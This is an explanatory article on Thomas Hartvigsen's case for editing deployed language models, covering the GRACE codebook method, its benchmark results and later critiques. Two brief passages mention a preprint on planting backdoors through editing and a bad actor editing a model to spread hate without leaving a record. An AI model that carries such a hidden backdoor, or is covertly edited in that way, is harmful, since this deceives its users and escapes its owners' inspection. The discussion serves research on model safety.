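# Thomas Hartvigsen on correcting deployed AI models instead of retraining them

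## Why he wants deployed models edited rather than retrained

Thomas (Tom) Hartvigsen is a machine learning researcher who works on keeping AI models correct after deployment. His curriculum vitae (Hartvigsen, 2025) lists him as an assistant professor of data science at the University of Virginia since August 2023 and, before that, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. Much of his work concerns health. His earliest papers were about predicting infections that patients catch in hospital, and the University of Virginia School of Data Science describes his research group as working on models for "ever-changing environments, especially for health care". Since 2022 he has argued that many mistakes in deployed models should be fixed with small, separate corrections as the mistakes appear, rather than by retraining the model.

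A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. A deployed model is a trained model that people are using, normally with its weights fixed. Retraining means training a model again, wholly or largely, on new or corrected data. Finetuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Model editing changes a model's behavior on chosen inputs and should leave the rest of its behavior as it was. An edit can be as small as one question paired with its right answer.

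Hartvigsen's interest is in lifelong editing, which means editing the same model again and again as errors come to light. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, define the task exactly. Call the model as first deployed f₀. Errors arrive as a stream of pairs (xₜ, yₜ), where xₜ is an input that the current model gets wrong and yₜ is the correct output. After each error the editor must produce a new model fₜ that meets three conditions:

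- fₜ(xₜ) = yₜ, so the newest error is gone;
- fₜ(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every earlier error i, so the old corrections still hold;
- fₜ(x) = y for the material on which the developer first trained the model, so its original performance survives.

The editor uses only the errors themselves. It cannot use the original training data, which are often proprietary or too large to handle, and it has no set of errors collected in advance for training.

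### The argument

Hartvigsen's argument starts from drift, the growing mismatch between a fixed model and a changing world. In a 2023 *Q&A* with the University of Virginia School of Data Science, he complains that nearly all of machine learning takes a "flat earth" view in which data do not change over time. *Lifelong model editing in large language models* (2023), a joint blog post on the editing work published by Microsoft Research, gives examples. Facts change, so a model that names the right US president becomes wrong after an election. Labels change too. When courts adopt new language for existing topics, the correct category for a document can shift, and a model trained on the old categories will misfile it.

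The court example comes from an experiment in which Hartvigsen and colleagues trained a model on US Supreme Court cases from 1946 to 1982 and tested it on cases from 1991 to 2016. They deliberately made the shift in labels larger than it had been historically by merging related topics in the older cases, such as the First Amendment and civil rights, and separating them again in the newer ones. The experiment therefore shows how label drift affects a model, but gives little evidence of how often drift that large occurs.

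Changing user needs are the third cause on the list, and the least well illustrated. The nearest example in the blog post concerns language models that make up biographical details about real people. The team edited an older model, GPT2-XL, to give sentences from Wikipedia instead, including one about the Canadian guitarist Brian Hughes. The model had been wrong from the start and somebody noticed later, so the error didn't come from a change in the world. That arguably helps Hartvigsen's case, since an error found during use needs fixing whatever its cause, but it means "drift" covers only part of what he wants to edit.

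In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (2025), Thede, Roth and colleagues, including Hartvigsen, compared successive snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. After filtering, they counted more than 100,000 factual changes a month. That count overstates how much the facts themselves changed, because some database changes concern old facts. One of the resulting questions is about who supervised the doctoral studies of Omar Khayyám, who died in the twelfth century. The dated facts in the same collection provide better evidence that models become outdated. All five language models the team tested did worse on recent facts than on those from before 2023.

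The argument also depends on urgency. According to Microsoft Research, people discover mistakes one after another and must correct them quickly. Thede and colleagues name medicine, law and education as fields where factual accuracy is critical. Neither source measures the harm caused by delay, but the argument assumes only that some errors must be corrected before the next version of the model is ready.

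Retraining is a poor way to fix such errors, and the best-known reason is its cost. It is also slow. Meta's LLaMA 1, the example in the blog post, took 21 days to train, so even an owner with unlimited money would have left a known error in place for three weeks. Even if training were free and instant, it would still be largely unknown which data to add or remove to correct one behavior without disturbing others. Someone who wants a model to stop inventing a guitarist's life story cannot look up the documents responsible. This problem gets less attention than cost, but it may last longer because cheaper chips would not solve it.

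Errors in a deployed model also appear one at a time, so its owner repeatedly has to choose between an expensive fix and none. The editing methods available in 2022 did not solve this problem because they were designed for a single round of corrections. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ten successive edits sharply reduced performance. They therefore called for an editor that keeps working as corrections accumulate, and tried to build one with GRACE, a method that stores corrections alongside the model and leaves its weights unchanged.

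Eric Mitchell, then a doctoral student at Stanford and the developer of a rival editing method, shares most of Hartvigsen's reasons. He told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, that it was unclear how to keep even very capable models up to date. He also said that retraining is expensive and that it is hard to know which of a model's billions of weights to adjust. The GRACE paper adds the requirement that a method handle long sequences of edits and learn only from the errors themselves.

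### What retraining costs

According to the blog post, training LLaMA 1 used 2,048 A100 chips for those 21 days and cost more than $2.4 million. That is about a million chip-hours at a little over $2.30 each, which suggests that the figure covers only computing time, not staff, data or failed attempts.

LLaMA's $2.4 million is far too low as a guide to the largest models of 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run to date, using estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. By July 2026 the record stood at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates have wide margins of error. The tenfold rise from GPT-4 is a fairer measure of growth over those three years than the hundredfold rise from LLaMA 1, which was never the costliest model of its day. It also roughly matches a separate Epoch AI finding that costs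 grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, based on 45 models that ranked among the ten largest by training computation when they came out.

Epoch AI also examined three AI companies and found that final training runs made up a minority of their spending on computing for research and development. A new model therefore costs much more to develop than its final run. But an owner who only wants to retrain a model, by repeating a known recipe on corrected data, can skip most of the experiments needed to develop a new one, so the cost of the final run is probably the right figure for retraining.

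The trend supports Hartvigsen's argument for the largest models, but much less so for small ones. The two main experiments in the GRACE paper used models of 60 million and 110 million weights, which are tiny by current standards, and the team itself finetuned the larger one on the court cases. Nobody needs to edit a model that small to save money, so the argument for editing it has to rest on speed, on not knowing which data to change, and on the risk of damage.

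That risk is also the better objection to finetuning, whereas the argument against retraining is mainly about money and time. The blog post notes that finetuning a large language model takes bigger chips than many research labs can reliably get, but finetuning on a handful of errors is still far cheaper than training from scratch. In the paper, Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that a model finetuned on errors as they arrive fits those few examples too closely, loses some of what it learned in its original training, and can even forget earlier corrections.

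### Who can afford to change a model

In the interview with the University of Virginia School of Data Science, Hartvigsen says that very few people can pay to train and retrain large models, which he calls "a big power imbalance". He presents editing as a way of "decentralizing the control of what knowledge is in different models", because people who cannot afford retraining "can afford to do small updates".

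This attractive idea holds only for users who have access to the model's internals. Hartvigsen does not raise this limit in the interview, but it can be inferred from how his method, GRACE, works. GRACE attaches to a layer inside the model. To make an edit, a user has to read the numbers that the layer produces for an input, find replacement numbers that lead to the right answer (the team used 100 steps of the standard training procedure for this), and substitute them whenever a similar input appears. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, can do this. Customers of a closed model, which a company runs on its own servers, can't, because they see only the text that comes back. The company could sell editing as a service, but it would still decide which edits to allow and so keep most of the control.

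Editing therefore spreads power only over open-weight models, and only to people with enough hardware to run them. *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Hartvigsen also co-wrote, loosens this restriction a little. It delivers the correction as ordinary text placed before the user's question, which a customer of a closed model could also do. The system still reads one of the model's internal layers to decide when a stored correction applies. It seems possible to replace that part with a separate program outside the model, though the result would closely resemble retrieval augmentation, the established practice of looking up stored text and adding it to the prompt.

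Because small updates take fewer resources, harmful changes are also easier to make. Hartvigsen's publication list includes a 2024 preprint, *Backdoor in Seconds*, on using editing to open vulnerabilities in large pretrained models.

### How much he claims

The 2025 paper on the limits of editing implies that developers would still train new models and use editing to keep the current one serviceable between releases. Thede and colleagues built a collection of changed facts spanning five months, which they describe as a typical gap between releases of large language models. They call frequent full retraining "prohibitively expensive."

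Hartvigsen's claim sounds broader in the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *Continually Editing Vision-Language Models*. He writes that deployed language models "will always make mistakes" and that as models get bigger, the classic ways to update them, including retraining, "become intractable", "especially when errors may arise sequentially" (Hartvigsen, 2026). With that last qualification the claim is reasonable, because no one can retrain a very large model every time a user finds a mistake, and it is consistent with the 2025 paper. Without it, the claim is literally false of the companies with the biggest models. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That sum covers the whole company and not one training run, but a firm with such a budget can plainly train a model again.

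Hartvigsen's emphasis has shifted over time. In a 2022 workshop abstract, he and his colleagues did not mention the cost of retraining. They attributed errors to unrepresentative training data and shifts in the inputs, and objected that existing editors damage the model and lose their own fixes. The full paper of that year mentions "costly retraining" without giving a price. In 2023 he emphasized the price, along with the argument about power. By 2025 he was talking mainly about users and who gets to correct a model. In the University of Virginia School of Data Science's *Tom Hartvigsen Receives $1M NIH Grant for Multimodal AI*, he speaks of "giving people agency to hone AI tools to their specific needs", and the 2026 abstract adds that expert users, who are most likely to find errors, usually have no part in maintaining the model.

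The modest version of the claim implies something not stated in the sources, that GRACE's stored edits will not carry over when the developer releases a successor with new weights. GRACE files each correction under numbers taken from one layer of one model, and the replacement numbers work only in that model. The list of errors and right answers remains usable, so the developer can add it to the next round of training or the user can enter the edits again. Either way, someone has to check at every release which old mistakes have come back.

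## How his editing method works and what it achieved

Hartvigsen and colleagues presented GRACE (General Retrieval Adaptors for Continual Editing) in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Language models process text in a stack of layers. Each layer represents the text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes it to the next. GRACE works at one of these layers and replaces that layer's output when an input resembles a known mistake. It keeps its corrections in a store called the codebook.

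### Making and using an edit

One example in the paper is a model that names Swine Flu as the latest pandemic when the answer should be COVID. Fixing this takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer of the model.
2. Run the question through the model and save the embedding that reaches the chosen layer. This is the key.
3. Search for a replacement embedding, the value, that makes the later layers produce "COVID". The search uses gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. Only the value changes.
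4. Give the key a radius, written ε, which sets how close a later input must come to count as a match.

For every later input, GRACE takes the embedding h that reaches the layer and finds the nearest key k, with its value v and radius ε. The output of the layer is then:

- v, if d(h, k) < ε;
- L(h), otherwise.

Here d is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and L(h) is the layer's output without GRACE. An input that resembles no stored error therefore gets exactly the same answer as the original model would give.

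This all-or-nothing rule seems to matter. Hartvigsen and colleagues built another version that blends stored corrections instead of picking one. On question answering, it scored .25 on the model's original test and .27 on past edits, while GRACE scored .69 and .96.

A model has a separate embedding for each token (a word or part of a word). For models that write text, the team replaced only the embedding of the prompt's last token. For classification, they copied the stored value to every token.

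### When edits come close together

If every error got its own key, the codebook would be a list of memorized answers. GRACE therefore has rules for combining and separating edits. Imagine that embeddings are points on a line and that the codebook has a single key at 0, with a starting radius of 1. What happens next depends on where the new error falls and what its right answer is:

- **Add.** An error at 2.5 is too far away for two circles of radius 1 to overlap, so it gets its own key, also with radius 1.
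- **Expand.** An error at 1.5 with the same right answer as the old key needs no new entry. GRACE adds the starting radius to the old one, which becomes 2 and now covers the new error.
- **Split.** An error at 1.5 with a different right answer gets its own key, and both keys get a radius of 0.75, half the distance between them, so that their circles just touch.

Splitting can undo earlier corrections. If the old key has expanded to a radius of 2 to cover the error at 1.5, and an error with a different answer then turns up at −1, the split cuts the old key's radius to 0.5. The point at 1.5 now lies outside that radius, so the mistake there returns. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2024) report in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* that GRACE does lose some edits this way. These losses break the second condition in Hartvigsen's definition of the task, that old corrections must still hold.

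### The three experiments

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on a question-answering model (T5), a classifier of Supreme Court documents (BERT) and a text generator (GPT2-XL). The table compares GRACE with ordinary finetuning on each error as it arrives. T5's scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the right answer, and BERT's are accuracy. GPT2-XL's are perplexity, which falls as the probability the model assigns to a text rises, so lower is better.

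| Model | Edits with GRACE | Keys used | Original test: unedited | Original test: GRACE | Original test: finetuning | Past edits: GRACE | Past edits: finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 1,000 | 137 | .72 | .69 | .56 | .96 | .82 |
| BERT | 381 | 252 | .99 | .81 | .52 | .82 | .52 |
| GPT2-XL | 1,392 | 1,341 | 15.98 | 15.84 | 1,449.3 | 7.14 | 28.14 |

The T5 result is the most impressive, since GRACE made a thousand corrections with 137 stored entries and little loss on the original test. The data made this easier, though, because the thousand inputs were five wordings each of 200 questions. One key per question would already have meant five edits per key, and GRACE averaged 7.3. One key covered five ways of asking which war Carlos W. Colby fought in. Other data compress much less well. When Rizwan and colleagues ran GRACE on CounterFact, a collection of invented facts with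 more varied wording, 300 edits took 1,682 entries, presumably because the researchers also stored paraphrases of each edit.

With BERT, GRACE easily beat finetuning, but accuracy on cases from 1982 to 1991 still fell from .99 to .81. The .99 comes from the paper's table and may be wrong, since the text gives it as the accuracy on the training cases instead. Some loss was probably unavoidable because similar documents from different periods needed different labels. The unedited model got about 420 of the 931 later cases wrong, but GRACE needed only 381 edits, so earlier corrections had probably generalized to some later cases.

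With the biographies, nearly every fix needed its own key because every correct sentence was different, so GRACE stored the answers one by one. This did almost no harm to the model, whereas finetuning severely damaged GPT2-XL's ability to predict ordinary web text. Surprisingly, a single stored value could also make the model produce a whole sentence.

The errors in this experiment were authentic, as the paper says, but they came from GPT-3, a larger model that the team could not edit, rather than from GPT2-XL, the model being repaired. GPT-3 had written the 238 biographies, and annotators had marked the false sentences. The team first finetuned GPT2-XL on the accurate sentences so that it could stand in for GPT-3.

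### What the comparison leaves out

The paper compares GRACE with a method misleadingly labeled "Retrain", which periodically finetunes the original model on all the earlier edits but not on the data first used to train it for its task. On T5, this method scored .99 on past edits but only .27 on the original test, as expected from training only on corrections. The experiments did not include retraining a model on its full original data with the errors corrected. The results therefore show that GRACE beats other inexpensive fixes, but the case against full retraining still rests on its cost and delay.

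Hartvigsen and colleagues also tested some rival methods under conditions they weren't designed for. MEND, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues developed, normally trains in advance on sample edits. Here it had to learn from the stream of errors alone, and it scored .25 and .27 on T5. Hartvigsen and colleagues also replaced SERAC, another of Mitchell's methods, with a simplified version. The comparison is fair for the task they defined, in which no sample edits are available, but it provides little evidence of how the rival methods perform for a model owner who has them.

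Even GPT2-XL, the largest of the three models, has only 1.5 billion weights, and the results are now dated. Newer methods have also outscored GRACE on its own tests. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) average each method's scores on the original test and on past edits. Their method, SoLA, reaches .96 on the court cases, against .82 for GRACE. On T5 the gap is smaller, .86 against .83.

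### How far an edit should reach

A useful edit must also correct similar inputs that the editor never saw, such as rewordings of the question. How well it does this is called generality. GRACE does not extend the correction to facts that follow from the corrected one. Locality is how well the edit leaves unrelated behavior alone. In GRACE the radius controls both generality and locality, because a wider radius covers more rewordings but also more unrelated questions.

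Hartvigsen and colleagues examined this trade-off by making 3,000 edits to T5 with different starting radii and in different blocks of layers. They held back some wordings of each question to test whether the edits would carry over to them. According to Microsoft Research, a starting radius of 0.1 left the score on the original test unchanged at .72 and kept nearly all past edits in most blocks, but the codebook grew to about 2,000 keys for most blocks. A starting radius of 3.0 reduced that to around 800 keys in the middle blocks and corrected many more of the held-back wordings, but the score on past edits fell to about .9 and the score on the original test fell slightly.

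The choice of layer mattered as much. In block 6, late in the model, even the wide radius produced one key per edit and poor results on unseen wordings. This is probably because GRACE can only group questions that the chosen layer already places near each other. T5's middle layers, unlike its late ones, placed rewordings of a question close together.

Prompts can be close together in a model's embeddings without being close in meaning, though, which limits what any radius can do. Rizwan and colleagues give the example of an edit to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". A model may place "The twin city of Portsmouth is" closer to it than "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", because the first two share more of their wording. A radius wide enough to include the paraphrase then also includes the prompt about Portsmouth. They looked for such cases in CounterFact, choosing unrelated prompts that shared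 many words with the edit. In an early layer of T5-small, the unrelated prompt was closer than the paraphrase 46% of the time. For GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7b, the figure was 10% or 11%.

GRACE's results on the same small T5 model depended on the choice of test data. After 1,000 edits from zsRE, the question set that Hartvigsen's team had used, Rizwan and colleagues found that GRACE answered 99% of paraphrases correctly and left 73% of unrelated answers unchanged. After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, it answered only 14% of paraphrases correctly and left 86% of unrelated answers unchanged. The unrelated questions in zsRE share neither wording nor subject with the edits, which makes it easier to score well on paraphrases.

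Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, tried larger starting radii on LLaMA-2-7B, from 1 to 500, but paraphrases still failed to match. Each conflict between edits led to a split, and repeated splits shrank the radii until they covered little beyond the original questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the last token's embedding is a poor summary of meaning in models that generate text one token at a time. In later tests on LLaMA-3-8B, reported in *LadderEdit* (2026), GRACE also generalized poorly. After 2,000 edits it had perfect locality but a generality of only .34.

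A single starting radius is also crude because facts differ in scope. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *BalancEdit*, which Hartvigsen co-wrote, use the example of renaming a cat. The correction might concern one particular cat, a breed or the whole species, and each needs a different range. They criticize GRACE for giving every edit a small and similar range. Their own method, built for models that also take images, estimates a separate radius for each edit from its distance to a reworded question and to the same question paired with a blank black picture.

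Hartvigsen and colleagues give GRACE's users little guidance on choosing the starting radius. They used 0.5 for T5 and 1.0 for the other two models, and suggest that outside data could help to tune the setting. But they argue for GRACE on the grounds that it needs only the errors themselves, and a user with only one error has no such data. The user also can't safely copy a setting from another model. Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) tested codebook editors in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* and found that the best radius settings differed by orders of magnitude between models.

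### What GRACE costs to run

The entries take up little storage. Each consists of a key, a value and a radius, a total of 1,537 numbers for T5. The 137 entries in the main experiment added about a third of one percent to the size of the model.

Searching the codebook slows the model each time someone uses it. Hartvigsen and colleagues timed T5 over 5,000 edits, which produced about 4,500 keys, and found that the edited model took 1.32 times as long to answer as the original. The delay stayed constant as the codebook grew, because the hardware can compare an input with all the keys at once as long as they fit in memory. This delay is noticeable but probably tolerable for a small model. The figure may not apply to large models, where a single layer accounts for less of the computation, although *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) describes the overhead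 as "non-negligible".

Editing time varies more. On GPT2-XL, GRACE took 0.13 seconds per edit and finetuning took 0.26. On BLIP-2 OPT, a model that answers questions about images, Guo and colleagues found that GRACE took 32.67 seconds and finetuning a single layer took 3.91. Even half a minute is far less than retraining takes, but whether GRACE is faster than finetuning evidently depends on the model and the setup.

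About 5,000 edits is also the largest number that Hartvigsen and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that real deployments may need more.

### Inspecting and undoing edits

According to Hartvigsen and colleagues, keeping corrections outside the weights also lets people inspect and undo them. An editing method that changes the weights leaves no separate record of its changes, which makes a harmful edit hard to trace. With GRACE, the owner can detach the codebook and check which inputs trigger each entry and what answer it produces.

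The stored edits can be inspected, within limits. During 1,000 edits, the team tracked how many held-back questions fell within each key's radius. Some keys covered a steady number, while others varied a lot. Tracking this is useful for spotting an edit that reaches too far. But a stored value is a list of numbers with no readable meaning, so learning its effect requires running the model or keeping a written log of the corrections.

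Microsoft Research's claim that the separate codebook "helps to undo any edit at any time" is less well supported. Removing the whole codebook restores the original model exactly, but the rules for combining edits make it harder to remove a single correction. If a key covers seven corrections, deleting it to cancel one also cancels the other six. And if a key's radius has shrunk from 1 to 0.75 to make room for a neighboring key, deleting the neighbor does not widen it again. An owner could solve both problems by keeping a log of all the errors and rebuilding the codebook without the unwanted correction, but that is more work than deleting an entry.

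The GRACE paper reports no test of undoing edits. In 2026, Luo and colleagues ran a small one on their own method, which gives each edit a separate module and never alters its key afterwards. They edited five answers, then deleted the keys for four. The model went back to its original wrong answers on those four, including the date of a 1905 earthquake, and kept the fifth correction. They describe this as the first reversible editing in the literature. Hartvigsen and colleagues had claimed the ability three years earlier, but Luo and colleagues have better evidence for it. Their design avoids the problem by giving up the merging that kept GRACE's codebook small.

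## Where editing falls short, by his own account and his critics'

### Does a fix reach what follows from it?

A stored correction supplies only the answer stored with it, as Hartvigsen and colleagues admit in the GRACE paper. If an edit changes the model's answer for the latest pandemic to COVID, its answer for the second-to-last should become Swine Flu, but that answer stays the same. Widening the edit's radius wouldn't help, because if the second question were close enough to trigger the edit, the model would answer "COVID" to that one too.

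Some critics see failures like this as a reason not to correct facts inside models at all. Pinter and Elhadad (2023), in *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, oppose the practice however well a method performs. They argue that language models are trained to continue text plausibly, so if most people write that Los Angeles is the capital of California, a well-trained model should be expected to repeat the mistake. Some questions also have no right answer to insert. A model asked which government agency faked the moon landing needs to challenge the question, and replacing one agency with another would not improve its answer.

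The title refers to the number of facts. Pinter and Elhadad put the notable ones at more than 100 million and argue that facts change faster than anyone could correct them one at a time. Their figure comes from Wikidata and counts items, such as people and places, so the number of facts about those items must be higher. The total matters less for Hartvigsen's purposes, because he wants to fix the errors that users run into, and most facts never come up. But Pinter and Elhadad argue that choosing which facts to edit introduces bias. Edits to other facts can also easily change obscure ones by accident, and nobody thinks to check them afterwards. This criticism seems right, though the bias in what gets fixed would affect any system that depends on people reporting mistakes.

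Pinter and Elhadad's objection about consequences comes closest to GRACE's own limit. A model that learns that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also conclude that he is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, but models changed with existing editors often failed to draw such conclusions. They add that keeping a set of beliefs consistent after a change can be NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case, and conclude that editing will at best get the consequences approximately right. This is probably true, but every other way of updating a model, including retraining, has the same difficulty, and an approximate result may be good enough.

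Pinter and Elhadad would rather keep facts in a store outside the model and look them up when needed. Changing a fact then means updating a database, and the system can cite its source. They concede that this isn't a complete fix, because GPT-3 often gave outdated answers even with the current facts in its prompt. They also accept editing as a tool for studying how models work. GRACE doesn't fit neatly on either side of this dispute, because Pinter and Elhadad define editing as changing a model's weights, which GRACE never does. The external stores they recommend include ones made of embeddings, but GRACE can't cite a source.

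Other critics want to repair editing rather than abandon it. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, a 2024 critique, argues that editing is a necessary research direction because deployed models should be able to learn new facts and people should be able to control a model's individual beliefs.

Hartvigsen responded by measuring the problem. In *TAXI*, Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024) cite the objection about the ocean and the spoon and agree that poor generalization makes it more serious. They used hand-written lists of animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and musical instruments to build 976 edits, each of which moves a subject to a new category. If a cobra becomes a dog, for example, it should bark and play fetch. The edit mentions only the new category, so the model has to infer those properties.

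The team edited Llama-2 7B with finetuning and with ROME, a method that writes a new association directly into one of the model's weight matrices. They also tested the unedited model, adding a sentence before each question that asked it to imagine that the subject belonged to the new category. Nineteen people received the same instruction and answered 100 multiple-choice questions each. The table gives the share of correct answers.

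| | The new category | Properties that should change | Properties that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | .03 | .14 | .78 |
| Finetuning | .98 | .23 | .73 |
| ROME | .78 | .43 | .76 |
| Sentence in the prompt | 1.00 | .47 | .91 |
| People | not measured | .86 | .91 |

The best method was right on 47% of the properties that should change, while people were right on 86%. Finetuning is the most worrying case because it nearly always taught the model the new category, yet the model did no better than guessing on the properties that should have changed with it. A developer who checked only the edit itself would think it had worked. Powell and colleagues warn that inconsistent editing risks "instilling false confidence" in developers and users.

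The best method changed nothing inside the model and relied on its ability to reason from a sentence, so a stronger model than Llama-2 7B would probably score higher with the same sentence. The team did not test GRACE, but if GRACE edits behaviors in isolation, as its developers write, it should leave most of these properties unchanged.

The edits in TAXI are deliberately false, which makes the right consequences obvious but also makes the scores a rough guide to real corrections, some of which have few consequences. Powell and colleagues add that they used only concrete, everyday categories and that results for abstract ones could differ. They take the scores above chance as a sign that consistent editing is possible in principle, but Pinter and Elhadad would probably not find 47% reassuring.

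TAXI is also in tension with Hartvigsen's earlier work. GRACE makes small fixes that disturb as little as possible, whereas Powell and colleagues want an editor to produce "widespread changes across a range of knowledge". A single radius around a stored question can't both keep a fix narrow and produce such wide changes.

A later critique suggests that some edits don't capture the meaning of the edited sentence. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods that change weights. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model then completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it gave the same answer when "is" was changed to "is not". Editing the model with the negative sentence instead made little difference. All nine methods failed on negated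 questions across four datasets, and all did much worse when the model had to judge whether the new fact was true or false. The team attributes this to edits that tie a name to an answer and largely ignore the words between them.

They class GRACE as retrieval and leave it out of the critique. Their explanation concerns changes to weights, so it does not apply to GRACE, but GRACE may still show the same failure. A sentence with "not" added may well be close enough to the original to trigger the stored answer.

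### Do edits hold up at scale?

The other dispute is over reported success rates. Editing methods had often scored nearly perfectly in their developers' tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested them on more realistic question answering and found a success rate of only 38.5%, even with single edits. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods failed drastically. The team traced the gap to flaws in how earlier papers had evaluated editing.

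Thede and colleagues, including Hartvigsen, ran a much larger test, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. It used all 506,035 questions in WikiBigEdit, their collection of Wikidata changes. Before editing, five models with seven or eight billion weights got about 82% of the questions wrong. The team applied the changes in eight batches, then tested the models on the edited questions, reworded versions, versions in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective, and related facts that should have stayed the same. Other questions required combining two edited facts.

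ROME and MEMIT, a related method that can write many facts at once, collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE lasted longer. It keeps its edits in a separate copy of some of the weights and uses either the copy or the original for each question. Its accuracy still declined steadily and returned to its starting level within 10,000 edits, about 2% of the collection.

Retrieval augmentation did far better. The team stored every question with its answer and added the two closest entries to the prompt for each new question. Accuracy on the edited questions was almost perfect, as expected, because the store contained the same questions word for word. The 79% accuracy on reworded questions and 66% on questions in character are more impressive. Answering took at most twice as long, even with the whole collection in the store. But accuracy on reworded versions of older questions fell as the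 store filled up, because the search increasingly returned irrelevant entries.

LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning that trains small added modules and leaves the original weights alone, also outperformed the editing methods without slowing the model's answers. Plain LoRA worked well for about 100,000 edits, then declined, eventually to the starting accuracy or below. Thede and colleagues got better long-run results by merging the newly trained modules with the earlier ones after each batch. Merging did worse than plain LoRA at first but better after about 100,000 edits, with little forgetting.

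Thede and colleagues do not list GRACE among the editors they tested, but they mention it as an earlier retrieval approach that generalized poorly in other researchers' tests. A direct comparison would have been useful, because their retrieval system works much like GRACE. One difference is that their system used a separate model, built for the purpose, to compare questions, while GRACE relies on the edited model's own embeddings. This may explain much of the gap in performance on reworded questions.

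Retrieval barely helped with implied facts, though. For example, the collection pairs the fact that the podcast is named after the iPod with the fact that Apple makes the iPod. The question "Who makes the product the podcast is named after?" doesn't mention the iPod, so the search has little to match with the second fact. The system found both facts in only 10% of cases, and even then the models struggled to combine them. In TAXI, by contrast, the researchers had put the relevant sentence in the prompt themselves.

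These results count against specialized editors, which Hartvigsen had spent years developing. They largely support Pinter and Elhadad's recommendation, made two years earlier, to use retrieval to keep a model up to date with the world. But they don't support full retraining, since retrieval and LoRA both keep the existing model in use. The idea behind retrieval is also close to the one behind GRACE.

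LoRA's success is harder for him to reconcile with the GRACE paper's argument that finetuning on errors makes a model overfit and forget, but the two findings are compatible. The GRACE argument was about single errors as they arrive, whereas the LoRA modules were trained on batches of roughly 27,000 to 122,000 questions. Retrieval is the serious alternative to an editor for someone who needs to fix one mistake today and can't wait for a batch that size.

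### Why edited weights fail

Hartvigsen also helped to investigate why methods like ROME and MEMIT break down. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, studied editors that work in two steps. The editor first searches for an output vector v that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes a weight matrix W₀ into a new matrix Ŵ that produces this vector. MEMIT does so by minimizing:

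λ Σ‖Ŵk₀ − W₀k₀‖² + Σ‖Ŵkₑ − vₑ‖²

Here k₀ stands for inputs whose outputs should stay the same, kₑ for inputs that represent the edited facts, and vₑ for their target outputs. The first sum protects old knowledge, the second inserts the new facts, and λ sets the balance between them.

The formula has no term that directly limits how large the matrix becomes over many rounds of editing. On Llama3-8B, the norm of the edited matrices, a measure of the overall size of their numbers, grew more than tenfold over 10,000 edits with MEMIT. It doubled with AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge. A language model adds up the outputs of its layers, so a layer with larger outputs has more influence on the result. After MEMIT's edits, the five edited layers accounted for 85% of the total size of those outputs, and one that had contributed about 1% now contributed almost 40%. The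 model produces the new facts because the edited layers outweigh the rest, but it loses general abilities that depend on the other layers. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking".

They also found overfitting. An unedited Llama3-8B gave facts that it knew an average probability of .49, but after editing with one method it gave the new facts .99. Their own editor, ENCORE, stops the search for an output vector as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable one. It also adds a penalty for moving the matrix away from its original values:

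λₙ‖Ŵ − W₀‖²

With both changes, models went through 10,000 edits with no noticeable loss on six general language tests. Limiting the growth also limited the damage, which is good evidence for the explanation. The edits themselves worked less well. On Llama3-8B, 78% of reworded prompts favored the new fact over the old one, and only 60% of neighboring facts stayed intact. The edits were also made in batches of 100, which is easier than correcting errors one at a time.

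GRACE avoids this failure because it never changes the weights. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that a bad actor could edit a model to produce more hate. As a partial answer, they present a codebook that others can inspect, but an attacker could choose a method that leaves no such record.

Edits must also survive other changes the owner makes to the model. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, including Hartvigsen, tested 417 combinations of methods. They found that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run tends to damage edits, and that the result depends heavily on whether the editing or the compression comes first.

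### Editors of 2026

Newer editors last much longer. MEMIT can make 10,000 edits in one joint calculation, but it ruins the model if it makes them one after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues, several of whom had also written the critique about negation, address this problem in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026). They derived an update rule for single edits that gives the same weights, after each edit, as one joint calculation over all the edits so far. The match is exact only when the edited layers don't affect one another's targets.

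The team also proved limits on how much the weights can grow after t edits. Under the paper's assumptions, worst-case growth is proportional to t for methods that ignore earlier edits and to log t for methods that partly account for them. With the new rule, growth stays below a fixed bound. The first result fits the collapse that Thede and colleagues saw, since the original ROME and MEMIT ignore earlier edits.

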